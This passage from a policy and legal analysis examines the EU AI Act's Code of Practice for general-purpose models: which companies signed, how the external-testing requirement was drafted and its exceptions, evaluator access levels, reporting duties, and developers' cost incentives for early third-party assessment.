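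It also left Articles 53(4) and 55(2) referring to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one no longer exists. Read literally, these articles would mean that no provider adheres to an approved code and that every signatory has to prove its compliance by other means. Recital 41 resolves this by stating that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". It cites Article 54(2) as one of the provisions that allow this, but Article 54 is about EU representatives, and the lawmakers evidently meant Article 55(2).

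### No standard to follow

No harmonised standard covers general-purpose models, and none is close to being ready. CEN and CENELEC, two of the recognised European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021. The European Commission has asked them for standards in ten areas, such as risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, but all for high-risk AI systems. Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for those systems, but for the duties on general-purpose models only "as applicable".

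Even the high-risk standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" that October to speed them up. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules in the Omnibus. The Commission expected the first of these standards in 2026 and would then have to review them.

Farrell and Shamir estimated that setting a European standard can take up to three years, and longer for a subject as technical as general-purpose AI. If the Commission requested a standard at the end of 2026, it might not have one before the end of 2029. They thought the timing of the request would depend largely on how well the Code worked. If they are right, the Code's success may delay a presumption of conformity for its signatories.

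Providers cannot fill the gap with an international certificate. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, but the Commission has rejected it as a substitute for the quality management standard that the Act needs for high-risk systems, because its goals and definitions differ from the Act's.

| How a provider shows compliance | Legal effect | Available for general-purpose models |
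|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Presumption of conformity for the duties it covers | No |
| The Code | Evidence of compliance, based on a text the Commission considers adequate | Yes |
| Other adequate means | Evidence that the provider must explain and the Commission assesses | Yes |

### What signatories get in practice

Most of the benefits of signing come from how the European Commission has chosen to supervise. For signatories, it plans to focus its enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code, which gives them a fairly definite list of things to do. On outside testing, the AI Office would presumably first check whether the company used a qualified independent evaluator or came under one of the Code's exceptions. Without the Code, the discussion would start from the words "state of the art" in Article 55, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what they mean.

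The Commission also expects to send signatories fewer requests, because they already report their activities under the Code. It promises them "increased trust", which has no legal meaning but may influence which company an understaffed office examines first.

The advantage most firmly based in the Act is that the Commission takes commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, although Article 101 does not specify whether they raise or lower it. The Commission has indicated that it may treat commitments a provider has carried out as a mitigating factor, which suggests that signing alone would not reduce a fine. The other advantages are promises about supervision, and the Commission could change its approach.

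Signing also has a legal disadvantage, because it replaces a vague duty with specific promises. If two developers test a new model thoroughly with their own staff and hire no outside evaluators, the one that has not signed can argue that its evaluation was state of the art and cite recital 114, which treats internal and external testing as alternatives. Unless an exception applied, the signatory has to explain why it departed from a commitment. The Commission cannot fine it under Article 101 for breaking the Code alone, because it has to find a breach of the Act. But the signatory would have lost its main evidence of compliance and given the AI Office an obvious place to start investigating.

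### What the others have to show

A provider that does not sign has to justify its own methods, for instance in the gap analysis that the Commission suggests. For outside testing, the company might state that it used no independent evaluator, describe a separate internal team with full access to the model, and argue that this team was at least as likely to find systemic risks as an outside evaluator. Even if the argument succeeded, the company would have had to justify its methods against a Code it had rejected, and in more detail than a signatory that had followed the Code's measure.

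According to the European Commission, its requests to non-signatories may continue throughout a model's life and cover any modifications. A company that does not sign because it wants to avoid paperwork may therefore have more to do than if it had signed.

Bertuzzi, the journalist who later reported on the outdated compute threshold, foresaw much of this in a July 2025 interview for *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025). He predicted that the voluntary Code would set the benchmark for everyone and said that companies that refused to sign would be "putting a target on your back". He also thought that the Commission could start sending requests for information in September 2025 and build a case before its powers took effect. Providers did not have to answer such requests until August 2026. Bertuzzi doubted how far the Commission would follow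 through, since its enforcement of other digital laws had not been "very muscular".

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission badly wanted signatures because, according to Bertuzzi, it was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and support from AI companies was the best proof it could offer. Mistral, the French developer, was among the first to announce that it would sign. Twenty-six companies initially signed. The Commission now lists 21 for the whole Code, but the list does not show who left or why.

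The number of signatories doesn't reliably show how many companies have promised outside testing of powerful models. The signatories include large developers but also much smaller firms such as Pleias, Open Hippo and Dweve. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and plans none may still sign the Safety and Security chapter if it specifies which of its models the chapter will cover. The transparency and copyright chapters probably matter more to most of the small firms.

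xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, limited its signature to the Safety and Security chapter because it supported the safety provisions but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions overreach. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. On outside testing, it has made the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

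The Act does not clearly allow a provider to sign only part of the Code, as xAI did. Article 56(7) allows a provider without systemic-risk models to limit itself to the Article 53 duties, which is roughly the reverse of xAI's choice. Bertuzzi had expected the Commission to accept partial signatures only as a last resort, because the copyright chapter would mean nothing if every large provider opted out of it. The Commission accepted xAI's signature, and the only penalty for leaving out a chapter is losing the benefit of the Code for that chapter. A court may never rule on the matter, since neither xAI nor the Commission has a reason to bring a case.

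Meta refused to sign the Code after what it called a careful review, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

Kaplan had a point about outside testing, because the Code calls for independent evaluators and the Act does not. But the Code is voluntary, so it can go further than the Act without adding to anyone's legal duties, and Meta was free to decline it. His complaint is stronger if the AI Office treats the Code as the minimum when it reviews a non-signatory's gap analysis. The Commission accepts in principle that other means of compliance can be adequate, but it is still unclear how much they may differ from the Code.

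Other companies, such as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. For any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, the legal consequence is the same as for Meta, though their absence does not show that they considered the Code and rejected it.

A signature is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. The signatories' models averaged 27.6, against 26.3 for the rest. Almost all the difference came from one category, use and deployment, in which the signatories scored 63.0% and the others 46.8%. *MÖVE* attributes this to the kind of companies involved. The signatories in the sample were mostly businesses selling access to their models, which need published rules for customers anyway, while many of the others were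 research labs releasing models for free. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. The comparison covers only four signatories and doesn't measure safety testing. It also cannot show whether anyone broke the Act, since much of the documentation that Article 53 requires goes only to authorities and business customers.

### Leaving the Code

The European Commission says a signatory may withdraw "at any time" and mentions neither a notice period nor a penalty. A developer could in principle sign in July 2025, leave in May 2026 and release a new model in June without using an independent evaluator.

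A company that withdrew from the Code would still have its duties under the Act, and it would have to demonstrate compliance by other means. The AI Office would still have the Framework and any Model Reports the company had submitted. If those documents described outside testing as part of the company's approach to systemic risk, it would have to explain why it no longer needed any. Public embarrassment might deter a company from withdrawing more than the law does, since its name would disappear from the Commission's list of signatories.

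When the Code changes, signatories will also have to decide again whether to sign, because a new version does not bind them automatically. The AI Office has promised to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. The Commission will share the new text with signatories and invite them to sign it, but it has not specified what status a company would have if it kept to the old version.

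## What the Code requires in outside testing

Article 55 does not specify who evaluates a model with systemic risk, and recital 114 allows internal or external testing "as appropriate". This could mean that each provider may choose who tests its model, or that the choice depends on the circumstances, so that for some models only outside testing would be appropriate. The Code's drafters had to write their own rule, and they rewrote it several times between November 2024 and July 2025.

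### From the first draft to the final text

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The first already provided for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office or suitable third parties. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act contained no such requirement. It also raised the questions of who could test the most complex models and whether testers who gained so much technical insight could keep it confidential.

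The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* recorded providers' concerns that there were still few evaluators, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might turn into a system of approval before release. Other groups wanted strict, mandatory testing. In response, the draft required an outside assessor for a risk only if a signatory could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The draft described this as consistent with recital 114, apparently taking "as appropriate" to depend on the circumstances. Under this draft, a large laboratory could probably have avoided outside assessment fairly often by arguing that a competitor already sold an equally capable model.

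*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) made external assessment the new default. Signatories would obtain independent external assessments before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* dates this draft to 11 March 2025 and reports that industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, thought the draft's safeguards were considerably weaker overall than those in the November draft, but welcomed the change that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The think tank interface (2025) described the question as "fiercely contested" and argued for stringent third-party assessments.

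One detailed objection came from Microsoft, whose German subsidiary sent *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to Germany's economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The statement names no author, but the German parliament's lobby register lists it under the subsidiary's entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft argued that the Act prescribes no particular method of evaluation and that recital 114 lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It added that there were few expert outside assessors and that criteria for judging the validity of their tests were still being developed.

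Microsoft proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when three conditions were all met: the model posed more risk than existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess it, and a qualified assessor was available. Even the second draft was stricter, because either of the first two conditions was enough to commit the provider to outside assessment. A company of Microsoft's size would rarely have met all three, since it would have had to conclude that its own staff lacked the expertise.

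The Future of Life Institute lobbied in the other direction. In its *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2024), in the same register, the institute states that it wants the Code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, keeps outside testing as the default but moves it from a separate commitment into an appendix. It is easier to overlook there, but it is still part of what signatories promise. The third draft called for outsiders to assess systemic risk, which included testing the model. The final text requires only the tests, so an outsider need not judge whether the company's whole case for releasing the model is sound. Microsoft signed the Code even though it did not get the optional clause it had wanted.

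### The default duty

Under Appendix 3.5, unless an exception applies, signatories must ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations", so a company cannot use external testing to replace its own.

The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Samwald and colleagues specify four that every signatory must consider:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
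- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks and any others they identify. An outside team that tests only a model's hacking skills covers just one of these risks.

Outside tests are part of the full risk assessment that a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. It must reassess if a serious incident, a material change in the model's capabilities, or anything else undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also update the Model Report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It need not repeat work that is still valid, but it may need outside evaluators again after release. The quick automated tests that companies run during training do not require outside evaluators.

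### Who counts as an evaluator

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and is free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. The drafters probably did not mean to exclude everyone who accepts a fee, though a very strict reading could, because somebody has to pay for the work. A more sensible reading allows fees but does not treat a testing firm as independent of a developer that provides most of its income. The Code gives no percentage, so the share of income that makes a firm dependent is a matter of judgement.

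To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must also have significant expertise in the risk in question, along with skill and experience in testing models. It must have appropriate information security and have agreed to protect any commercially confidential information it needs to access. Appendix 3.4 lists signs of expertise for the people who run evaluations, such as a relevant PhD, a widely used test of their own design or three years' work in the field. Any one of these can be enough.

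The second draft of the Code provided for outside assessors that the AI Office had recognised. In the final text, the signatory chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report, so the AI Office may not learn who did the testing until the model is on the market.

### Models that count as similarly safe

A signatory may do without outside evaluators for a systemic risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk. Under Appendix 2, the company first has to find a suitable reference, which must meet three conditions:

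- The model was on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company has sufficient visibility into the model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference. It must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks (quick standard tests), apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. There must also be no known difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. Where information is missing or measurements are uncertain, the company must leave a wide enough safety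 margin.

The visibility condition closes much of the gap in the second draft. The Code assumes that a company has enough visibility into its own models, but it assumes this for a competitor's model only if the company has everything it would need to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the model's parameters. So OpenAI, for example, could not normally use one of Google's models as its reference.

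The rule for older models is more lenient. A model from before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider ever tested it and no Model Report exists. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the final text with a statement by its drafters, names OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market. Each could be a reference for its own developer, unless there were reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Without such a rule, no company would have had a reference model when the Code began. But the rule presumes that the older models were safe enough without requiring anyone to demonstrate it. The rule should become less useful as new models move further ahead of those from mid-2025.

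The Code does not clearly prevent a company from avoiding outside testing through a series of small improvements. Suppose a company releases model B without such testing because it closely resembles model A, and then uses B as the reference for a slightly better model C. After several rounds, its newest model could be well ahead of A without an outsider having tested any of the later models. The AI Office could answer that B cannot serve as a reference because it skipped part of the full assessment and so never completed it. Appendix 2 gives this reading some support by referring to "previously exempted" parts of the process. It would be sensible for the Office to settle the point before a company tries this.

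A reference model can also lose its status, for example if an incident shows that it was more dangerous than its developer believed. The company then has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped, including the outside tests.

### When the search for an evaluator fails

The other exception covers signatories that fail to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying any they identify. The drafters' example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

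A company that uses this exception must treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. If its own tests put a model just below the level that would require stronger safeguards, the lack of an outside evaluation might be a reason to add them anyway. The Code doesn't specify how much extra caution is enough. Smaller companies may ask the AI Office for help in meeting the requirement.

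This exception matters more if demand for evaluators grows. The drafters wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have duties for models with systemic risk, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. If the number of qualified evaluators does not keep up, more companies will be able to claim truthfully that they could not find one.

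### What evaluators should receive

Once a signatory appoints an evaluator, it must give that evaluator the resources in Appendix 3.4, which fall under four headings. It must give its internal teams the same resources.

*Access* may include, "as appropriate", the model's internal workings and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. It may also include the version with the fewest safety measures. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. If an ordinary model declines a question about a virus, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but is trained to refuse, and testing the helpful-only version can show which is true.

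*Information* covers the model's specification, relevant training data, test sets and earlier evaluation results, again as appropriate to the risk and the method.

Testers must have enough *time* to design or adapt the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. A shorter test does not automatically break the commitment, but a company that allowed five days would need a good reason.

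*Other resources* include computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering support. Engineers are needed partly because software faults can make a model look less capable than it is. A company may rely on an outside evaluator's assurance that the evaluator has enough staff.

Before release, the company must not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs and outputs without express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train the model to do well on them.

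### How much access is adequate?

The Code's wording about access leaves a lot open to interpretation. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues tried to make it more concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They used published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts to define three access levels, which they matched to the Code's definition of "appropriate". That definition covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

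| Level | What evaluators can do | Information they receive | Matching standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Put questions to the model and read its outputs | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also examine some internal workings | Substantial | State of the art | A release with a significant jump in capability |
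| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all internal workings and retrain the model for tests | Comprehensive | More innovative methods | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

More access mainly reduces the danger that evaluators miss something. For instance, they can measure a model's abilities more precisely if they see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words as well as its final answers. But those probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage such risks, for example with an interface that lets evaluators study a model's internals without giving them its parameters. They acknowledge that this takes time from staff who may have little to spare.

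Where Appendix 3.5 applies, AL2 looks like a more natural starting point than black-box access, though the scheme is Charnock and colleagues' own and does not bind the AI Office. A company might argue that black-box access is always enough, because the scheme counts it as best practice and best practice can be appropriate. This is not very convincing for a major release, because the Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and one of its recitals allows less advanced methods only where they can conclusively rule out systemic risk. Charnock and colleagues also see black-box access as suitable mainly for minor updates and low-risk models, many of which would count as similarly safe and need no outside evaluator.

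### Access after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to let outsiders keep examining a model once it is on the market. They must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought if it has one, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety measures. The exception for similarly safe models also applies. Signatories can provide access through an online interface, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters.

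Researchers apply for this access, and the company must publish the criteria it uses to select them. The company writes those criteria and decides what number of researchers is adequate. For the version without safeguards, it may set stricter criteria and admit fewer people. A performance indicator in the second draft set a target of granting access within 30 days of a formal request, but the final text does not include any such time limit.

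Signatories also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their accounts. This protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat, and if they follow the company's published disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, as it could be for a flaw that would let anyone extract instructions for a weapon.

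These guarantees cover evaluators who get access after release. Appendix 3.5 contains no matching right to publish for those who test a model before release. The second draft included that right and also protected pre-release assessors from retaliation. Under the final text, evaluators must be free to reach their own conclusions, but their contracts can still require them to keep those conclusions confidential. This is probably the clause's most important weakness for the public, because companies can most easily keep private the findings that could still affect a release.

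### What the AI Office learns

The AI Office should learn more than the public, mainly through the Model Report. Measures 7.2 to 7.4 contain the parts about outside testing.

Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and to describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether and how outside evaluators' input influenced the decision. The company doesn't have to follow their advice. The Code's second draft would have required it to record any disagreement with the evaluators' conclusions, but the final text doesn't explicitly require this. A company that ignored a warning would still find it hard to describe its decision honestly without mentioning the warning.

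Under Measure 7.3, a company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can request more samples. The company must also describe the access and resources it gave to outside evaluators, or arrange for them to tell the AI Office directly. Direct reporting seems better, since the evaluators know best whether they could actually work for the full four weeks they were given. A company that relies on the similar-model exception must explain how the new model and the reference model meet each criterion.

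Under Measure 7.4, the company must submit any available reports by its outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must show which exception applied. The word "available" leaves a small gap, because a company whose evaluators gave only an oral briefing would have no report to submit. Under a fair reading of Measure 7.3, the company should still have to include their results.

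Signatories must publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They need not publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model.

### A launch date and the weeks before it

Suppose a developer learns on 18 August 2025 that its new model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and it wants to release the model on Monday 24 November. It has no suitable reference model and has never worked with an outside evaluator. The timetable below ignores public holidays. The Code sets no length for the two periods marked as assumptions, so their lengths are invented.

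| Date in 2025 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Launch, with the Model Report due at the AI Office | Code |
| 10 to 21 November | The company studies the findings, decides whether to release and finishes the report | Assumption |
| 13 October to 7 November | Outside evaluators test the model for 20 business days | Example in the Code |
| 29 September to 10 October | The company chooses evaluators, agrees contracts and sets up access | Assumption |
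| 29 September | Last day to confirm the Framework | Code |
| 1 to 26 September | Public call for evaluators, open for 20 business days | Example in the Code |
| 1 September | Last day to notify the Commission of the model | Act |

The company therefore has to start looking for evaluators twelve weeks before launch. Eight of those weeks come from the drafters' two examples of 20 business days each. A developer with a standing agreement could skip the call for evaluators and most of the contract work, and start about six weeks before launch.

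The responsible managers must approve, or "confirm", the Framework within four weeks of the company notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the launch. If the company notified on 1 September, these deadlines fall on 29 September and 10 November, so it must confirm the Framework by 29 September. The AI Office must then have access to it within five business days, by 6 October. An established developer would normally have a Framework already and would only need to update it.

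The evaluators would start work on 13 October, six weeks before release, but developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch. If the final version were materially more capable than the one tested, the evaluators' results would not be adequate for it, and the company would have to arrange further tests or move the launch. The Code has no rule on how close the tested version must be to the final one, but the assessment has to cover the most advanced versions.

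If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days after launch, in this case by 15 December. In the meantime, it must provide an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. The interim report need not include the evaluators' own reports, so the AI Office might not see them until three weeks after the model went on sale.

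### How the exceptions change the timetable

Suppose the developer has a model from June 2025 that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model matches it on biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control but is much better at hacking, so the developer needs outside evaluators only for cyberattacks. The process still takes twelve weeks, because even a single risk needs a search and a test, but the developer has fewer contracts to arrange and fewer kinds of expertise to find.

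If the new model matched the old one on every risk, the company would need neither the call nor the outside tests. It would still have to complete its internal assessment, run the benchmarks for the comparison and justify the exception in its Model Report. It might be ready in October. If the June model then lost its status as a safe reference on 15 January 2026, the company would have until 15 July to find another reference or have outsiders test the newer model, and could keep selling the newer model in the meantime.

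If nobody qualified had applied by 26 September, the company could also save time by dropping the four weeks of outside testing and launching as soon as its internal work was complete. A company in a hurry therefore has an incentive to hope its search fails. The duty to account for the extra uncertainty weakens that incentive, but the company itself judges how much uncertainty there is.

The timing of the call is easier to check, because the dates alone show whether the search was early. If the developer opened the call on 27 October, it would close on 21 November, the last working day before launch. It would have run for the full 20 business days, but even an excellent applicant could not have tested the model in time, so it would not count as an early search in any useful sense.

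Bad terms are harder to police. A company could open its call early enough but offer little money, a week of access and a strict confidentiality clause. If every qualified evaluator declined, it could claim that it had failed to appoint one. The exception does not expressly require reasonable terms, though one week of access would be hard to reconcile with the resources in Appendix 3.4. Signatories also accept that the AI Office should interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Office could reject the claim on that basis, but it would need to see the terms. The Model Report does not have to include them, so the Office would have to ask the company or the evaluators who declined.

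## Why a developer would pay for assessment before fines were possible

A developer that commissions outside testing on the Code's terms has to pay for it, commit engineers' time and perhaps delay a launch. A company that thought only about money would have compared starting early with waiting until August 2026, when fines became possible.

Starting early pays if

k < (p_late − p_early) × F + B

where:

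- k is the extra cost of starting early, in euros;
- p_late is the chance that the Commission eventually fines the developer if it waits;
- p_early is the same chance if it starts early;
- F is the size of the fine, in euros;
- B is the value of everything else the developer gains by starting early, such as easier sales or fewer accidents.

This comparison is an inference about incentives and does not come from any developer's account of its own decision.

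The difference between p_late and p_early is easy to overestimate. A developer that waits may still test its model internally, as the Act allows. If its own team is good, outside assessors may reduce the chance of a fine only slightly. Outside assessors probably make more difference for a company with weak internal testing, or for a signatory, which has promised to use them.

### An invented example

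Starting early looks like a bargain in the following example, where every figure is invented except the legal limit on fines. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €600 million. Suppose starting early costs it an extra €2 million and brings no benefit except a lower chance of that fine. Because €2 million is one three-hundredth of €600 million, the developer recovers its money, on average, if the chance falls by about a third of a percentage point, for example from 1% to 0.67%.

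The maximum is an unlikely fine for a company that tested its model reasonably well but used no outsiders. With smaller fines, early action has to make a much bigger difference:

| Size of the fine (F) | Cut in its probability that repays €2 million |
|---|---|
| €600 million | 0.33 percentage points |
| €60 million | 3.3 percentage points |
| €15 million | 13.3 percentage points |
| €6 million | 33.3 percentage points |
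| €1 million | None is large enough |

The developer may also think a fine is improbable. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the AI Office investigates its testing, a 20% chance that an investigation finds a breach, and a 25% chance that a breach leads to a fine. The overall chance of a fine is then 0.5%. If outside assessment halves the chance of finding a breach, the chance of a fine falls to 0.25%. With the maximum fine, the assessment would save €1.5 million on average, less than its €2 million cost. With a fine of €60 million, it would save €150,000. Fines alone would then be a poor reason to start early, and the other benefits would have to justify the rest of the cost.

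Fines alone give small developers even less reason to act. A company with a turnover of €50 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, so it would have to cut its chance of that fine by 13.3 percentage points to recover the same €2 million. That sum is also 4% of its annual turnover.

Having to leave the EU market could hurt a developer more than a fine. If the large developer earned €4 billion a year in the EU and had to withdraw its products there for two months, it could lose nearly €670 million in sales. A very small chance of that might matter more to its managers than a larger chance of a modest fine.

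The extra cost is uncertain too. Charnock and colleagues warn that giving evaluators more time requires more oversight from the company and may delay a release. If testing delays a new model by a week and the company permanently loses €1 million in sales a day, k rises from €2 million to €9 million. Early action then has to cut the chance of the maximum fine by 1.5 percentage points to break even.

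### Reasons to start early

Delaying an assessment may save a developer very little if the model stays on sale after August 2026. Suppose a signatory releases a model in November 2025 and puts off a €2 million outside assessment until August 2026. If it borrows at 5% a year, paying nine months later saves it €75,000. Paying at once would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of the maximum fine by about one in 8,000. If the signatory replaces the model before August, however, it saves the whole €2 million. The case for early assessment is therefore strongest for models the developer expects to sell for a long time.

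Assessment before release also lets a developer fix problems by retraining the model or adding a safeguard before customers build products on it. Nine months later, the same changes could disrupt those products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) cites tests by the British and American government institutes that found safety problems in time for developers to fix them before release.

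Finding evaluators takes time as well. Under the Code's examples, a developer new to outside testing needs about twelve weeks, so one that began its search on Monday 3 August 2026 could not launch a tested model until around 26 October. A company that had already been through the process would have a contract, a secure way of giving access and testers who knew its systems. It would also avoid a queue if its competitors all started looking in August. Developers had reason to worry about such a queue. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association of leading AI developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that experts who combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field are scarce.

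An early assessment also gives a developer an independent opinion from before the model's release, which it cannot obtain later even if it repeats the tests. If the Commission asks in 2027 why the company thought a model safe in November 2025, a report from that October is much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards. It would support a claim of good faith and make negligence harder to prove. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an independent assessment can help a company show in court that it took reasonable care. It is uncertain how much weight the Commission would give such a report.

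Developers that act early may also influence what the AI Office regards as "state of the art". In an August talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) thought that if the Office noticed good new research, it might well ask companies to adopt it within eight to twelve months. Campos runs SaferAI, an organisation that advises on risk management and rates companies' safety frameworks. Brundage and colleagues also expect early customs about access and disclosure to act as "soft law" and limit what later regulation can realistically demand.

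This gives developers a reason to start early, but those that want undemanding rules later have an incentive to start with a modest arrangement. If several large companies give outsiders a week with the ordinary version of a model, that may start to look normal. But if one company gives them a month with a version that has no safeguards, the AI Office can ask the others why they don't.

### Reasons to wait

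The AI Office had promised to be patient with signatories while they put the Code into practice, and a developer could reasonably expect that patience to last a while. Campos predicted gradual enforcement because companies cannot change their practices overnight. He guessed that they would have to meet about three quarters of the Code's commitments by mid-2026. A company that believed him might have put off outside testing as part of the remaining quarter.

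Testing methods were also unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum noted that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. A developer could pay for a test in October 2025 and learn a year later that the AI Office considered the method inadequate. p_early would then be barely lower than p_late. Still, an outside test with an outdated method is easier to defend than no outside test, especially since the Commission has said it will take the field's immaturity into account.

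The Code's two exceptions let some signatories lawfully avoid paying for external assessment, and a company that qualified for either would have gained few legal benefits by paying anyway.

A more serious concern is that internal documents or a helpful-only version of the model could leak. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking that assessors can protect information before sharing it, and giving them only what they need. It adds that assessors may be unable to fully replicate a company's tests if the techniques reveal trade secrets or the software cannot be shared safely. A company without secure arrangements had a good reason to delay assessment until it had built them, but also a reason to start building them early.

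A developer might also fear what the assessors would find. If they warn of a danger and the developer releases the model unchanged, their report becomes evidence that it knew. The chance of a fine could then be higher than if it had never asked for the assessment, making p_early greater than p_late. A developer willing to act on bad news would not have this incentive to wait. Companies are unlikely to give this reason for waiting, so it remains an inference.

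### The hope of postponement

In June 2025 a developer could reasonably doubt that the duties would begin on time. According to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*, Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. On 26 June Meta's German subsidiary declared that it was lobbying for a pause in implementing the Act and a longer enforcement process, according to the Lobbyregister entry *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025).

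On 3 July, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. The text on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website covers both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. Those duties were due to start a month later, and the Code had not yet been published. Most of the signatories use AI rather than build large models, but they included the heads of Mistral and of Black Forest Labs, which makes image models.

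Google and others wanted something more limited, a grace period for complying with the Code. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Kroet that the end of 2025 was being considered as the date for implementing the Code. But at a press briefing the next day he said of the law itself that "there is no grace period, there is no pause", according to IAPP. The year that followed is still informally called a grace period.

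The possibility of a delay lowers the value of starting early. If q is the chance that lawmakers postpone the duties and the fines for long enough to remove the danger, the saving on fines falls to (1 − q) × (p_late − p_early) × F. To justify starting early, a developer that put q at 50% in July 2025 would have needed to cut the chance of the maximum fine by two thirds of a percentage point instead of one third. That is still a small cut, so a large company that took the maximum fine seriously had little reason to wait. For a company that expected a fine of €15 million, the necessary cut would have risen from 13.3 to 26.7 percentage points, and waiting would have looked sensible.

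Mistral asked for a two-year delay and within weeks announced that it would sign the Code. A company can lobby against a deadline while preparing for it, so the letters are good evidence of what companies wanted but not of whether they were getting ready.

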